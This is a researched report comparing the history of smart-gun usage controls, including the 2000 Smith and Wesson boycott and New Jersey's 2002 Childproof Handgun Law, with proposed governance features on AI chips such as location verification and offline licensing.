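# The backlash against smart guns and what it predicts for AI chips with governance features

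## How smart guns and governed AI chips work

A smart gun is a firearm with a built-in check that lets only an authorized user fire it. American statutes call the handgun version a "personalized handgun". Engineers have worked on smart guns since the mid-1990s, at first to protect police officers from attackers who grab their pistols, and later also to keep children, thieves and suicidal relatives from firing the guns. The idea met with boycotts, a long fight over a state law and pressure on shops that tried to sell the guns in the United States, where few people own one today.

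AI chips are the processors that data centers use to train and run AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The US government has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, and some researchers and lawmakers now want controls on the chips themselves, such as a location check or a license that expires. A smart gun's lock and a chip's license are both usage controls, which are mechanisms built into a product that can block, limit or report its use.

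### How a smart gun decides whether to fire

A smart gun adds two parts to an ordinary one. *A Review of Gun Safety Technologies* (Greene, 2013), a survey for the research agency of the US Department of Justice, calls them the authentication mechanism and the blocking mechanism. The block starts out engaged, so the gun cannot fire. When someone picks the gun up, a sensor reads an object they carry or a feature of their body, and the electronics compare that reading with a record of authorized users stored in the gun. If the two match, a current drives a solenoid, a small motor or a piezoelectric element (a material that changes shape under voltage) to move the block out of the way. The trigger then works as it would on any other gun. Otherwise, the block stays in place. Developers aim for this whole process to take less time than a shooter needs to handle and fire a conventional gun.

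The gun also has to lock again. The pistol from Biofire, a Colorado startup, stays unlocked until the user puts it down, according to Biometric Update. Greene describes a prototype shotgun that locked itself once the user's hand had been off the grip for more than a second.

In the radio-token design, a reader in the gun broadcasts a short-range signal and a token on the shooter's body replies with a code. The simplest tokens have no battery and draw their power from the reader's signal, so they fit inside a ring. A Florida company built a shotgun on this principle in 1998. The Armatix iP1, a German .22 caliber pistol, used a watch instead of a ring. Biometric designs need no token. A fingerprint sensor usually sits on the grip where the finger rests anyway, and Biofire's pistol accepts a fingerprint or a face, whichever it recognizes first. *Smart Guns, the Law, and the Second Amendment*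 (Stevenson 2020) also mentions a much rarer design with a keypad on the handle. It is the only one of the three in which the shooter has to stop and do something extra, which is to type a three- or four-digit PIN.

### Refusing the owner and accepting a stranger

A smart gun can make two kinds of error. It can stay locked when its owner tries to fire it (a false negative), or it can fire for a stranger (a false positive). Greene applies these terms to the whole gun, so a jammed cartridge in an old revolver is also a false negative. By the same standard, an ordinary gun has the worst possible false positive rate because it fires for anybody.

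| Design | How it can refuse the owner | How it can accept a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Radio token | Token left in another room; radio interference; flat battery | Stranger has the token, perhaps because the owner kept it beside the gun |
| Fingerprint or face | Gloves, wet or dirty hands, a badly placed finger; flat battery | Sensor takes the stranger for the owner |
| PIN | Owner forgets or mistypes the code under stress; flat battery | Stranger has seen or guessed the code |

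For biometric guns, the two errors trade off. No two readings of the same finger are identical, so the designer has to decide how close a match must be. A loose setting rarely refuses the owner but accepts more strangers. Greene suggests plotting one error rate against the other, as engineers do for other detectors, and comparing guns by their curves. A token's code either matches or it doesn't, so errors with token guns depend mostly on who is wearing the ring.

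The National Institute of Justice's *Baseline Specifications for Law Enforcement Service Pistols with Security Technology* (2016) require that a pistol still be able to fire if its security device malfunctions or detects an attempt to jam it. The pistol as a whole may fail at most once in 2,000 rounds on average. This default favors an officer who needs the gun to work, but it also means that a thief who can break the electronics ends up with a working gun. A parent who keeps a pistol in a bedside drawer might well prefer one that locks when its electronics fail, since otherwise a child could fire it after the battery ran down unnoticed.

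People who carry guns for a living worry far more about the first error. When Sandia National Laboratories surveyed police in the mid-1990s and got over 300 replies, concerns about reliability were almost three times as common as those in any other category. Biofire's founder, Kai Kloepfer, said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023) that a gun that works only for its owner is an obvious idea, and that the hard part is making one that *always* works for its owner.

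Early hardware gave people some reason to worry about the reliability of smart guns. Three prototypes from the manufacturer FN fired 1,500 rounds between them with one mechanical incident, but the authorization system behaved erratically and a hard knock could defeat the mechanism that blocked firing. Kodiak Industries, a Utah firm, reported an expected failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for its fingerprint lock, but this was the company's own figure and covered only the lock. As of 2013, Greene found no public data demonstrating the reliability of a complete smart gun.

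### What the lock is supposed to prevent

The harm that advocates mention most is shootings by children. National counts usually combine these with accidental shootings by people of all ages. In 2023, accidental shootings killed 463 people and injured over 27,000, according to the Massachusetts General Court's *Special Legislative Commission on Emerging Firearm Technology Final Report* (2025). Smart guns would not have prevented all of these, because some owners accidentally shoot themselves or others with guns that correctly recognize them. Stevenson cites a study of accidental and undetermined gun deaths in Maryland and Wisconsin, which concluded that smart guns would have prevented 37 percent. Applying that percentage to the 2023 deaths gives about 170 lives saved a year, but this is a crude estimate because the study covered only two states and was published in 2003.

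Suicide is a far larger category, accounting for over half of the almost 47,000 US gun deaths each year, according to the Massachusetts commission. A smart gun can help only when the person tries to use someone else's gun, typically a teenager with a parent's pistol, and the total does not separate those deaths from suicides by owners. The case for a lock is strongest for the young. Stevenson reports research that suicidal teenagers without access to a gun usually do not find another method, and that about 90 percent of attempts with a gun are fatal, compared with 8.5 percent of attempts by other means.

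Stolen guns are the third target. Thieves take hundreds of thousands of guns from American homes and cars each year, according to Stevenson, and many go straight to the black market. A gun that fires only for its former owner would be worth little there. School shootings overlap with this problem, since three-quarters of the shooters used a family member's gun.

The startup LodeStar has claimed that smart guns could save 100,000 lives a decade, a quarter of all gun deaths. If the accident figures above are roughly right, almost all of those lives would have to be saved by preventing suicides and crime. Smart guns would also have to be in the homes that the guns used in those deaths come from, and people who buy a safer gun may not be the ones who leave guns lying around.

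### How a gun reaches its buyer

Most new guns in the United States go from the maker to a wholesale distributor and then to a dealer. The dealer must hold a federal firearms license and run a background check before handing a gun to a private buyer. Each of these businesses chooses what to sell, so a maker, a dealer and usually a distributor must agree to sell a new kind of gun before customers can decide whether to buy it.

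As Stevenson explains, a federal statute bars the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees most household goods, from making rules for firearms, and Congress has also shielded the gun industry from much of the liability that pushes other manufacturers toward safer designs. The states are therefore the most likely source of a mandate, meaning a legal duty to sell or buy only products that have the usage control.

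The National Rifle Association (NRA) is a membership organization and the best-known lobby for gun owners. The National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF) is the firearm industry's trade association and represents the businesses in the chain just described. The NSSF's *Factsheet Smart Gun* (2021) says the industry does not oppose development of the technology and supports federal research grants for it, but strongly opposes mandates.

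### Three controls for AI chips

Chip controls address a problem that begins after the sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that neither exporters nor US officials can reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country. In one case it describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data center to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China. A governance feature is a usage control on an AI chip that serves a regulator's or exporter's purpose, such as detecting that shipment to China. Chips with such a feature are called governed chips, and the rest are called ungoverned.

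Location verification checks that a chip is where its seller or owner says it is. A server at a known site sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that takes *t* seconds puts the chip at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometers and cannot be in mainland China. An operator can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer. The chip must also prove its identity, or another machine in Singapore could answer for it.

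Under offline licensing, a chip needs a license that covers a set amount of computation. Once the chip has done that much, it slows down or stops until it receives a new license. A smuggled chip would become useless after a while if the issuer refused to renew its license. An earlier paper, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), describes a similar scheme in which a security module on the chip requires a license key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically.

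Workload metering records the amount or kind of computation a chip performs, but on its own it doesn't block anything. A developer could use it to prove to an outsider that a training run stayed below a legal threshold without revealing the code or data. Offline licensing also needs such a meter to detect when a license has been used up.

Of the three, only location verification has clearly reached customers by late 2026. Nvidia announced opt-in software for monitoring fleets of its GPUs in December 2025. TechInformed, citing Reuters, said the customer-installed program would estimate which country a chip is in from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that the software, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available for free in May 2026. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect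 American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by the end of November it covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs, and Nvidia had decided to require it of cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. Nvidia set that requirement itself, and making it law would take something like the Chip Security Act, which was still a bill on November 12, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

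As far as public announcements show, offline licensing and workload metering are still proposals, but many of the parts exist. CNAS noted in 2024 that some firms already sold hardware with features they could switch off remotely, and that leading chips could attest to the software they were running. These parts could not yet resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to add that protection.

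Smart guns and governed AI chips are similar as engineering. Both have to recognize permitted use, and both can fail by stopping a legitimate user or letting the wrong one through. But a smart gun serves its owner, who decides who may fire it, while a governed chip reports to, or waits for permission from, someone other than the company that paid for it. American gun owners, shops and lobbyists fought smart guns hard enough to keep them off the market for years, but their resistance may not predict how buyers of AI chips will treat governed ones.

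## How the boycott of 2000 punished Smith and Wesson

In March 2000 Smith and Wesson, then the largest gun maker in the United States, signed an agreement with the federal government that included a promise to develop smart guns. Gun owners and dealers boycotted the company. Its sales fell by more than a third within a year, and its British owner sold it for $15 million. But the smart-gun promise was one clause in a 23-page agreement, and many of the other clauses concerned how shops could sell guns. The boycott is therefore evidence of opposition to smart guns only to the extent that the smart-gun clause caused it.

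### From the lawsuits to the agreement

In October 1998 New Orleans sued Smith and Wesson for selling guns without locks or other safety devices. Dozens of cities then sued the company and its competitors, borrowing a tactic from the states' litigation against tobacco companies. By early 2000 Smith and Wesson faced more than 30 suits, according to Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history on a website critical of the gun industry. Andrew Cuomo, who ran the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), had also threatened a class action in December 1999 on behalf of the country's 3,191 public housing authorities.

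Much of what is known about the talks comes from Cuomo's memoir. One of his lawyers called five gun makers, and in January 2000 Ed Shultz, the chief executive of Smith and Wesson, finally answered. Shultz agreed to talk if the talks stayed secret, and the two sides met mostly at airports. In February Shultz brought in Paul Jannuzzo, the general counsel of Glock. By Cuomo's account, Shultz thought smart guns were feasible, but Jannuzzo disagreed. Glock left the talks in early March.

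Shultz settled the remaining terms in a five-hour meeting near Hartford on March 15, and the government announced the deal two days later. The other signers were the Treasury, HUD, the attorneys general of New York and Connecticut, and 11 cities and counties (HUD 2000). In return for the company's promises, the local governments suing it pledged to drop it from their suits.

### What Smith and Wesson promised

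The NRA's lobbying arm, the Institute for Legislative Action (NRA-ILA), posted the full text of the agreement as *Settlement Document* (2000). The agreement required Smith and Wesson to spend 2 percent of its annual firearms revenue on "authorized user technology" and to build it into every new firearm design within 36 months, except for collectors' guns. Designs already in production were exempt. The company would extend the technology to all its guns only if the eight makers with the largest US sales agreed to do the same. A customer who disliked smart guns could therefore have kept buying the company's ordinary revolvers, including its best seller, in production since 1899.

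The other terms covered much more ground:

| Area | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Locks and safety | An external lock with every gun within 60 days and a built-in lock within 24 months; handguns that a child under six cannot readily fire within 12 months; drop tests and firing tests |
| Magazines | No new pistol designs that accept older magazines holding more than 10 rounds |
| Tracing | A hidden serial number; a digital image of a fired casing from each new gun, if technically possible |
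| Dealers | At least $1 million of liability insurance where available; locked storage; electronic inventory; annual staff training and an exam; no sales at gun shows where any seller skips background checks |
| Buyers | A safety course or exam before purchase; one handgun on the day of sale and any others 14 days later |
| Enforcement | A five-member commission that could make Smith and Wesson cut off a dealer |

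Police forces and the military could get exceptions from the design rules by certifying that they needed them.

Smith and Wesson could sell only to dealers and distributors who accepted the code of conduct in writing. The clause that caused much of the trouble barred dealers from selling magazines of more than 10 rounds or semiautomatic assault weapons, and required them to "sell only firearms that comport with the design criteria of this Agreement." It was not limited to Smith and Wesson guns, so on a literal reading, a shop that wanted to keep the brand had to stop selling any competitor's gun that fell short of the standards. Those standards included the smart-gun rule, so from March 2003 competitors' new models would have needed the technology too. The agreement would then have worked a little like a mandate on every maker that wanted to sell through the same dealers.

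Smith and Wesson rejected this reading. In April it posted an annotated copy of the agreement on its website, explaining that dealers had to apply the terms only to Smith and Wesson products. The Violence Policy Center (VPC), a gun control group, published extracts in *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) and called the whole settlement a sham, since the company now claimed that the agreement mostly described what it was already doing. By that time almost four weeks had passed, and gun owners had made up their minds.

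### What the boycotters objected to

The NRA issued two statements on March 20, three days after the announcement. NRA-ILA's *The Smith & Wesson Sellout* (2000) listed four objections about buyers, four about dealers and six about manufacturers. Only one of the 14 mentioned smart guns, and it was about Smith and Wesson having to support legislation to develop the technology. The list left out the 36-month deadline, unless a general complaint about "unproven design standards" was meant to cover it.

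In the second statement, NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000), the NRA's chief lobbyist, James Jay Baker, attacked rationed sales, tests for buyers, "capricious changes to gun design" and promises about dealers that the company could not enforce. He never mentioned smart guns. He also complained that the press had focused on locks and serial numbers and missed the provisions that would affect everyone else.

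Some of the NRA's objections overstated the terms. The NRA claimed that nobody could buy more than one handgun in 14 days, but a buyer could pay for several at once and collect the rest two weeks later. It also claimed that dealers were barred from any gun show with legal private sales, but the agreement let them sell there if every sale at the show went through a background check. But the NRA was right that Smith and Wesson had made promises on behalf of other people. Robert Delfay, the president of the NSSF, made the same point, saying the company had conceded things it had "no power or authority to deliver."

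Distributors and dealers had practical reasons to be angry. A spokesman for RSR Group, Smith and Wesson's biggest customer, said the company had "agreed to something we can't adhere to," a remark that the libertarian magazine *Reason* (2000) quoted with approval. Hausman interviewed Bill Carter for *Small Arms Review*. Carter owned five gun shops around Houston and was one of the country's largest Smith and Wesson dealers. He spoke warmly of a 40-year relationship with the company but also objected to what the agreement would force dealers to do.

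It is less clear who started the boycott. *Smoking Gun* credits the NRA, but neither of the March 20 statements included a call to stop buying the company's guns. Gun Owners of America, a smaller and more hard-line group, urged its 200,000 members to boycott Smith and Wesson and to ask their dealers to stop carrying the brand, according to AP's *Gun Industry Punishment Probe Grows*. The NRA certainly added to the pressure. Its president, the actor Charlton Heston, appeared in television ads accusing the company's London-based owner of trying to bring back colonial control. At the NRA's convention that year, boycott signs surrounded the Smith and Wesson booth, according to the Washington Post's *How the NRA nearly put Smith & Wesson out of business* (2018). Many gun owners there believed that licensing and registration would lead to confiscation.

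The timing of the backlash suggests that customers objected more to the agreement Smith and Wesson signed than to its work on smart guns. The company was developing smart guns before it signed, and it continued afterward. In December 2000, at the height of the boycott, it made a deal with Remington to share the technology. Smith and Wesson's *Form 10-KSB* (2002), an annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, put its research spending for the year to April 2002 at about $1.9 million, of which the National Institute of Justice reimbursed $1.3 million under grants for a smart gun. Customers were coming back by then. The same report attributed the backlash to publicity about agreements "relating to the manner of selling handguns." However, a prototype in a laboratory is easy to ignore, and customers might have reacted differently if the company had put a smart gun on sale.

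The smart-gun clause probably did more to anger other manufacturers. Some of the lawsuits, including Camden, New Jersey's, argued that a gun was defective if a child or a thief could fire it. Manufacturers could answer that nobody knew how to build anything better, but now one of the best-known manufacturers had promised to do so within three years. In the week after the announcement, the Wall Street Journal pointed out that Smith and Wesson had agreed to things much of the industry called infeasible or impossible, and that this might hurt the other companies in court.

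Another objection applied to all the design rules, including those for smart guns. The NRA took the exceptions for police and soldiers as proof that the real aim was to end sales to private citizens. The gun-rights writer David Kopel made the point with heavy sarcasm in *Smith & Wesson's Faustian Bargain, Part I* (2000), a commentary on each clause. He wrote that police would still be able to get reliable guns, while ordinary people were apparently meant to die rather than defend themselves effectively.

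### How far sales fell

Popular accounts usually put the fall in sales at 40 percent. HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits* repeats that number and adds that the company closed two factories. The audited financial statements that the buyer, Saf-T-Hammer (2001), filed after the sale are the best check on both claims. The table combines these statements with the company's later reports.

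| Period | Net sales | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 to April 2000 | $112.0 million | $9.3 million |
| May 2000 to April 2001 | $70.7 million | $5.9 million |
| May 2001 to April 2002 | $76.5 million | $6.4 million |
| May 2002 to January 2003 | $69.0 million | $7.7 million |

Net sales fell 37 percent from the first year to the second, so the popular figure is about right. Gun sales alone may have fallen further, because net sales also include handcuffs, machining for other companies and several smaller lines. Together, these brought in about $18 million in the year to April 2002. If they brought in the same amount in each of the two earlier years, gun sales fell by about 44 percent.

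The claim about factory closures looks wrong. The accounts list two plants, in Springfield, Massachusetts, and Houlton, Maine, and both were still operating in 2002. The claim may come from a temporary shutdown, which would not show up in these filings. The new owners did cut 42 jobs in May 2001.

The boycott caused only some of the lost sales, because the whole industry was struggling. In May 2001, ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported that sales at one of Georgia's biggest gun shops had fallen about 20 percent in a year. Violent crime had fallen to a 30-year low, so fewer people wanted a gun for protection. Gun sales also tend to rise when buyers expect new restrictions, and George W. Bush's election had removed that fear. Ken Jorgensen, a Smith and Wesson spokesman, told ABC that the entire industry was down but "we've been off more than the average company."

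If the whole market had shrunk by the same percentage as the Georgia shop's sales, weak demand would account for about $22 million of the company's $41 million loss in sales, and the boycott for the other $19 million. But one shop is limited evidence, and the timing suggests that the boycott's share was larger.

In its papers on the acquisition, Saf-T-Hammer also reported unaudited sales of $84.4 million for calendar 2000 and $17.7 million for the first quarter of 2001. Together with the audited figures, these imply that Smith and Wesson sold about $9.3 million a month from January through April 2000 and about $5.9 million a month for the rest of that year and the first quarter of 2001. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come soon after the agreement and before the November election, so relief at Bush's victory cannot explain it. A decade of falling crime is also unlikely to have caused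 such a sudden change.

The damage to profits was worse. Gross profit fell from $30.8 million to $7.5 million, and the net loss grew from a tiny amount to $57.6 million. About half of that loss was a $29 million write-down of goodwill, an accounting entry left over from the company's purchase in 1987.

### The sale and the recovery

Shultz had left by September 2000. The owner, a British conglomerate called Tomkins, had paid more than $100 million for Smith and Wesson in 1987. In May 2001 it sold the company for $15 million to Saf-T-Hammer, an Arizona startup that made gun locks. The difference between the two prices exaggerates the damage from the boycott, because the $15 million bought only the shares. Smith and Wesson also owed Tomkins money. Tomkins forgave $23.8 million of the debt before the sale, collected $20 million right after it and kept a claim to another $30 million. Any buyer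 also had to take on the lawsuits, and according to Baker, Tomkins had made it widely known that it wanted to sell.

The agreement lapsed without anyone formally ending it. According to HuffPost, a HUD official in the Bush administration told the Wall Street Journal in 2001 that the department was not enforcing the agreement. Smith and Wesson received the same assurance informally but never got a written release, and in 2002 it was still warning investors that a court might hold it to the terms.

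Sales had begun to recover by then. Smith and Wesson made about 10,600 handguns a month before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and about 13,400 a month afterward. It attributed the growth mainly to Americans' concern for their security, but also to its return to American ownership, the change of president and the fading of the backlash. It had also won the right to distribute the popular Walther pistols. The company reported sales for the nine months to January 2003 that were 31 percent higher than a year earlier, but it later restated its figures for the year to April 2002, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. RSR, which had complained publicly, was its largest distributor, with about 15 percent of handgun sales.

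The company eventually went much further in the other direction. It brought out high-capacity pistols and its first assault-style rifle, and by 2010 it was selling more than 100,000 such rifles a year. In 2012 the NRA inducted it into a society for donors of $1 million or more.

### The antitrust inquiries

Within weeks of the agreement, the attorneys general of New York and Connecticut, Eliot Spitzer and Richard Blumenthal, began investigating whether the gun industry had conspired to drive Smith and Wesson out of business. Competitors may not legally do this, although individual shops and customers may refuse to stock or buy a brand. Four other states joined the investigation, and AP counted more than 20 subpoenas to manufacturers, distributors and others. Reason magazine objected that the officials were trying to force people to do business with Smith and Wesson.

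On April 26 seven gun manufacturers and the NSSF fought back by suing Cuomo, Spitzer, Blumenthal and officials from 14 municipalities, according to NRA-ILA's *Lawsuit Filed Against Gun Control Conspiracy* (2000).

The Federal Trade Commission opened its own investigation in August 2000 and closed it three years later without taking action, according to *Federal Trade Commission Closes File* (2003), an announcement by Sturm, Ruger, a competitor under investigation. A commission spokeswoman said the decision "does not mean that a violation did or did not occur," according to IndustryWeek's *U.S. Regulators Call Off Antitrust Probe Of Gun Industry* (2003). The inquiry produced no finding of a conspiracy, but the boycott could have happened without one, since dealers disliked the code, many customers felt betrayed and competitors stood to gain business.

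### Why no other maker signed

The government tried to reward Smith and Wesson and attract other signers. On March 18, HUD (2000) announced that it would direct public housing authorities to prefer guns from companies that adopted the code, and Cuomo urged mayors to do the same. Glock had important police contracts to lose, and its national sales manager said the company was reviewing the proposal, but by March 21 it had refused. Jannuzzo said the company refused because the agreement tried to control consumers' behavior and because its oversight commission would be more powerful than any regulatory agency. He did not repeat his earlier doubts about smart guns when giving these reasons.

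Beretta explained its own refusal in a statement that NRA-ILA (2000) posted that September. It objected to the insurance requirement for dealers, arguing that a pool of insurance money would attract more lawsuits. It also feared that the version of the code offered to other makers could force a company that invented an internal lock to retrofit it to existing handguns, a provision absent from the Smith and Wesson agreement.

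Even a gun maker that had no objection to the terms had good reason not to adopt them. In the year to April 2002, Smith and Wesson sold about 65 percent of its handguns to American consumers, 20 percent abroad and 15 percent to law enforcement. If other makers had a similar mix, a preference in public purchasing could help only a small part of their sales, while a boycott threatened most of them. The legality of the preference was also uncertain. Spitzer had suggested that law enforcement agencies stop buying from companies that had not adopted the code. One recipient objected, in a reply that NRA-ILA (2000) posted, that this seemed to invite officials to break competitive bidding laws.

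A gun owner who was angry with Smith and Wesson could easily buy a similar pistol from Glock, Ruger or Beretta. If all the large makers had signed together, buyers would have had few alternatives, and each maker would have lost far fewer sales to a boycott. But the first to sign would bear the whole penalty until the others followed, and the others would gain customers by holding back. The agreement's drafters seem to have understood this problem for smart guns, since they made the technology compulsory across the company's range only if the eight largest makers agreed to it. They attached no such condition to the dealer code, which applied only to Smith and Wesson's dealers.

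The other manufacturers also had little to lose by waiting. The presidential election was less than eight months away, and Bush's home state of Texas had already passed a law against cities suing gun makers. Cuomo recalled that the other manufacturers broke off negotiations because they expected Bush to give them immunity if he won. Cuomo was not a neutral witness, but the strategy worked. Thirteen states had barred such suits by 2000, and about 28 had done so by 2002. Courts threw out several of the remaining suits, including those from Atlanta and Miami-Dade, which had both signed the agreement. Congress gave the whole industry broad protection in 2005.

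Smith and Wesson never got the dismissals it had bargained for. Nine of the 11 cities and counties that signed the agreement had sued the company, and by July 2002 none of them had dismissed it from a suit under the agreement. News reports that they had done so appear to be mistaken, although the company had a reason to stress the lack of dismissals, because it was arguing that the deal did not bind it. Boston, which had made a separate settlement with Smith and Wesson, dropped its case against the entire industry in March 2002. The makers that had refused to negotiate therefore got the same result as Smith and Wesson, which had lost a third of its sales. A law that bound every maker at once could have spared the company this disadvantage, and New Jersey passed one for smart guns in 2002.

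## How New Jersey's 2002 law tied one sale to a ban on ordinary handguns

Governor James McGreevey signed New Jersey's Childproof Handgun Law on December 23, 2002. The law applied to every gun maker, so none could win customers in the state by holding out, as Smith and Wesson's competitors had done. But its ban on ordinary handguns would start only after a company delivered a smart gun to a dealer, and gun owners would know which company and which dealer to blame. A provision like this, which brings a mandate into force once a qualifying product is on sale, is called a trigger clause. New Jersey kept its trigger clause for more than 16 years, and the ban never took effect.

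### What the sponsors wanted

The idea came from Jacob Locicero, whose daughter Amy was murdered in 1993. About three years later he took it to Loretta Weinberg, a Democratic member of the state Assembly, according to CBS News' *Guns That Know Their Owners*. Governor Christine Todd Whitman at first backed a milder bill that would have required either a trigger lock or smart-gun technology on every handgun sold in the state, according to the New Jersey Governor's Office's *Whitman Urges Committee to Pass Safe Guns Bill* (1999). A dealer could have complied with an ordinary lock. By 2002 New Jersey already required dealers to supply a lock or a locked container with each handgun, and the sponsors of the 2002 law wanted a stricter requirement.

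The law's supporters defended it mainly on safety grounds. McGreevey compared it to existing rules for cars and toys. Weinberg said that a four-year-old would no longer be able to kill a playmate with a gun kept at home. Akin (2013) reported her remark in *New Jersey's Sword of Damocles*, for the New Jersey newspaper *The Record*.

The sponsors also hoped to speed up the invention of smart guns by promising customers to whoever built one. *Technologies of Violence*, by the Duke University law professors Blocher and Buccafusco, explains that the first company with a qualifying gun would have New Jersey's handgun market to itself until its rivals caught up or paid to use its patents. Fox News reported that Bryan Miller, who ran the campaign group Ceasefire New Jersey, predicted the law would soon permanently change how the industry designed guns.

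Opponents thought it was absurd to require a technology that did not exist. The Assembly passed the bill by 47 votes to 11, with 19 abstentions, according to NRA-ILA's *New Jersey Passes "Smart Gun" Bill* (2002). The NRA's new chief lobbyist, Chris Cox, called it a "de facto gun ban" in NRA-ILA's *Statement by NRA Chief Lobbyist Chris Cox on New Jersey ‘Smart Gun’* (2002). He also wrongly claimed it would outlaw owning any other gun.

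### What the law required

The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the sale of handguns* defined a personalized handgun as one with built-in technology that automatically limits its use "so that it may only be fired by an authorized or recognized user." The technology had to be part of the gun when it was first made, and the owner could not be able to switch it off easily. The law accepted radio tags, fingerprint readers and several other methods, but apparently not add-on devices. By 2013 the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT), whose smart-gun research the state had helped fund, was working on a conversion kit for existing guns. Under this wording, a gun fitted with the kit would not have counted as personalized.

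The state's Attorney General also had to find that the gun met the reliability standard its maker used for its own ordinary handguns or, if the maker had none, the standard the industry generally used. In *Brady Center lawsuit to use “smart” gun mandate to trigger handgun ban*, the gun-rights writer Kopel (2014) objected that a maker that also sold ordinary guns could set its own standard as low as it liked. He added that the industry's voluntary standards covered matters such as the pressure in the firing chamber, but not how often a gun should fire when someone pulls the trigger.

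Starting in June 2003, the Attorney General had to report to the governor and the legislature every six months on whether smart guns were available. Under the trigger clause, they counted as available once one manufacturer had delivered one production model to one licensed dealer or wholesaler "in New Jersey or any other state." A prototype did not count, but nobody had to buy the gun.

Once the Attorney General reported that smart guns were available, the state would wait about two years and then have the State Police draw up a list of approved models. Some months after receiving the list, dealers would be banned from selling any handguns except smart guns and antiques. Manufacturers and wholesalers would face the same ban, and knowingly violating it would be a crime.

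The ban covered any handgun that a dealer sold, including used ones, although news reports usually described it as a rule for new handguns. It was otherwise narrower than its opponents suggested. It did not affect rifles or shotguns, or handguns that people already owned, and it applied only to licensed businesses, so it did not stop private owners from selling to each other.

The law exempted handguns for official use by police, federal officers, the armed forces and the National Guard. It also exempted guns used only in matches sanctioned by the International Olympic Committee, USA Shooting or the Civilian Marksmanship Program. A seven-member commission, mostly from law enforcement, would meet at least once a year to decide whether smart guns were good enough for the state's police. If the commission decided they were, the Attorney General could extend the ban to police guns.

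Gun-rights groups objected to the police exemption, as they had to the one in the Smith and Wesson agreement. New Jersey's commission partly addressed this objection, but ordinary buyers would have had to accept smart guns before the police had approved them. The law also barred people from suing the state over any gun on its list. Scott Bach, who led the NRA's New Jersey affiliate, complained that the state was forcing people to rely on an unproven gun and then protecting itself from liability if the gun failed.

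The NRA also warned, in NRA-ILA's *New Jersey Legislative Update* (2002), that the ban would stand even if the only smart gun on the market were withdrawn. The law's text supports this. The Attorney General's reports stopped once smart guns were available, and the law had no procedure for reversing the finding that they were available. The State Police could remove a gun from the list, but this would only have left buyers with fewer guns to choose from.

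### Thirty months or three years

Some accounts put the delay before the ban at 30 months and others at three years. Both are reasonable, because the length depended on how quickly the State Police worked. Suppose the Attorney General had reported on January 15, 2015 that a smart gun was available.

| Step | State Police finish the list at once | State Police take the full six months |
|---|---|---|
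| Attorney General reports that a smart gun is available | January 15, 2015 | January 15, 2015 |
| Attorney General orders the list (first day of the 24th month after the report) | January 1, 2017 | January 1, 2017 |
| Dealers receive the list | January 2017 | July 1, 2017 |
| Ban starts (first day of the sixth month after the list) | July 1, 2017 | January 1, 2018 |
| Time from report to ban | 29½ months | 35½ months |

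The 30-month figure, which Kopel and others use, adds the 24 months before the list to the six months after it and includes no time for preparing the list. The three-year figure also includes the full six months allowed for preparation. When the sponsors tried to repeal the ban in 2015, the New Jersey Legislature's *Requires firearm retailers to sell personalized handguns* used both figures in consecutive sentences of its explanatory statement.

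The countdown to the ban started with the Attorney General's report. MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014), a report from NPR, and NRA-ILA's *N.J. Attorney General Rejects Brady Campaign Bid to Trigger Handgun Ban* (2014) make a more serious mistake by starting it when the gun reaches a dealer. A delivery could have no effect for a long time if the Attorney General did not report, or if he decided that the gun did not qualify, and both happened.

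### Why people who did not want a smart gun had to stop others from buying one

New Jersey's law meant that the state's gun buyers couldn't simply ignore smart guns, as people normally can with a product they dislike. If a shop in Ohio stocked one smart gun for one willing customer, anyone later buying a handgun from a New Jersey dealer could be limited to the smart guns on the state's list.

The cost to New Jersey's gun buyers could have been large. Armatix's iP1, the only candidate in 2014, cost $1,800 and came only in .22 caliber, which Kopel considered far too weak to be a good choice for self-defense. Suppose New Jersey dealers sold 10,000 handguns a year and each buyer had to pay an extra $1,000 for a smart gun. The delivery in Ohio would then cost those buyers $10 million a year, and they would be even worse off if they also disliked the gun. The shop, its customer and the manufacturer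 would pay none of this. New Jersey's gun buyers could protect themselves only by making sure that no dealer in the country took delivery.

Gun owners in other states had a weaker version of the same motive, because other legislators wanted to copy the law. A bill in California would have required smart guns within two years of the first one reaching the market. Members of Congress introduced similar bills in 1999, 2001, 2005 and 2013. Bill Pascrell, the New Jersey congressman behind three of them, told Akin that a working ban in New Jersey would lead to action in many other states.

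Dealers were the easiest people to pressure because just one of them could trigger the clause. Kopel suggested to NPR that no seller would want to be responsible for "imposing a handgun ban on New Jersey." In 2014, a shop in California and another in Maryland announced plans to stock the iP1, but both gave up after receiving many angry calls and messages.

The incentives for manufacturers were nearly as bad. An established company that launched a smart gun would trigger an eventual ban on its own best-selling pistols in New Jersey. A startup had no older products to protect and could in theory win the state's whole market, but that reward was distant and uncertain, while the anger of gun owners would be immediate. Rivals would have about 30 months or more to develop their own smart guns before the ban started. The Attorney General might decide the startup's gun did not qualify. After 2008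 a court might also strike down the ban, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *District of Columbia v. Heller* that the Constitution protects an individual's right to own guns in common use. Kopel thought a ban on everything except an $1,800 .22 almost certainly violated that decision.

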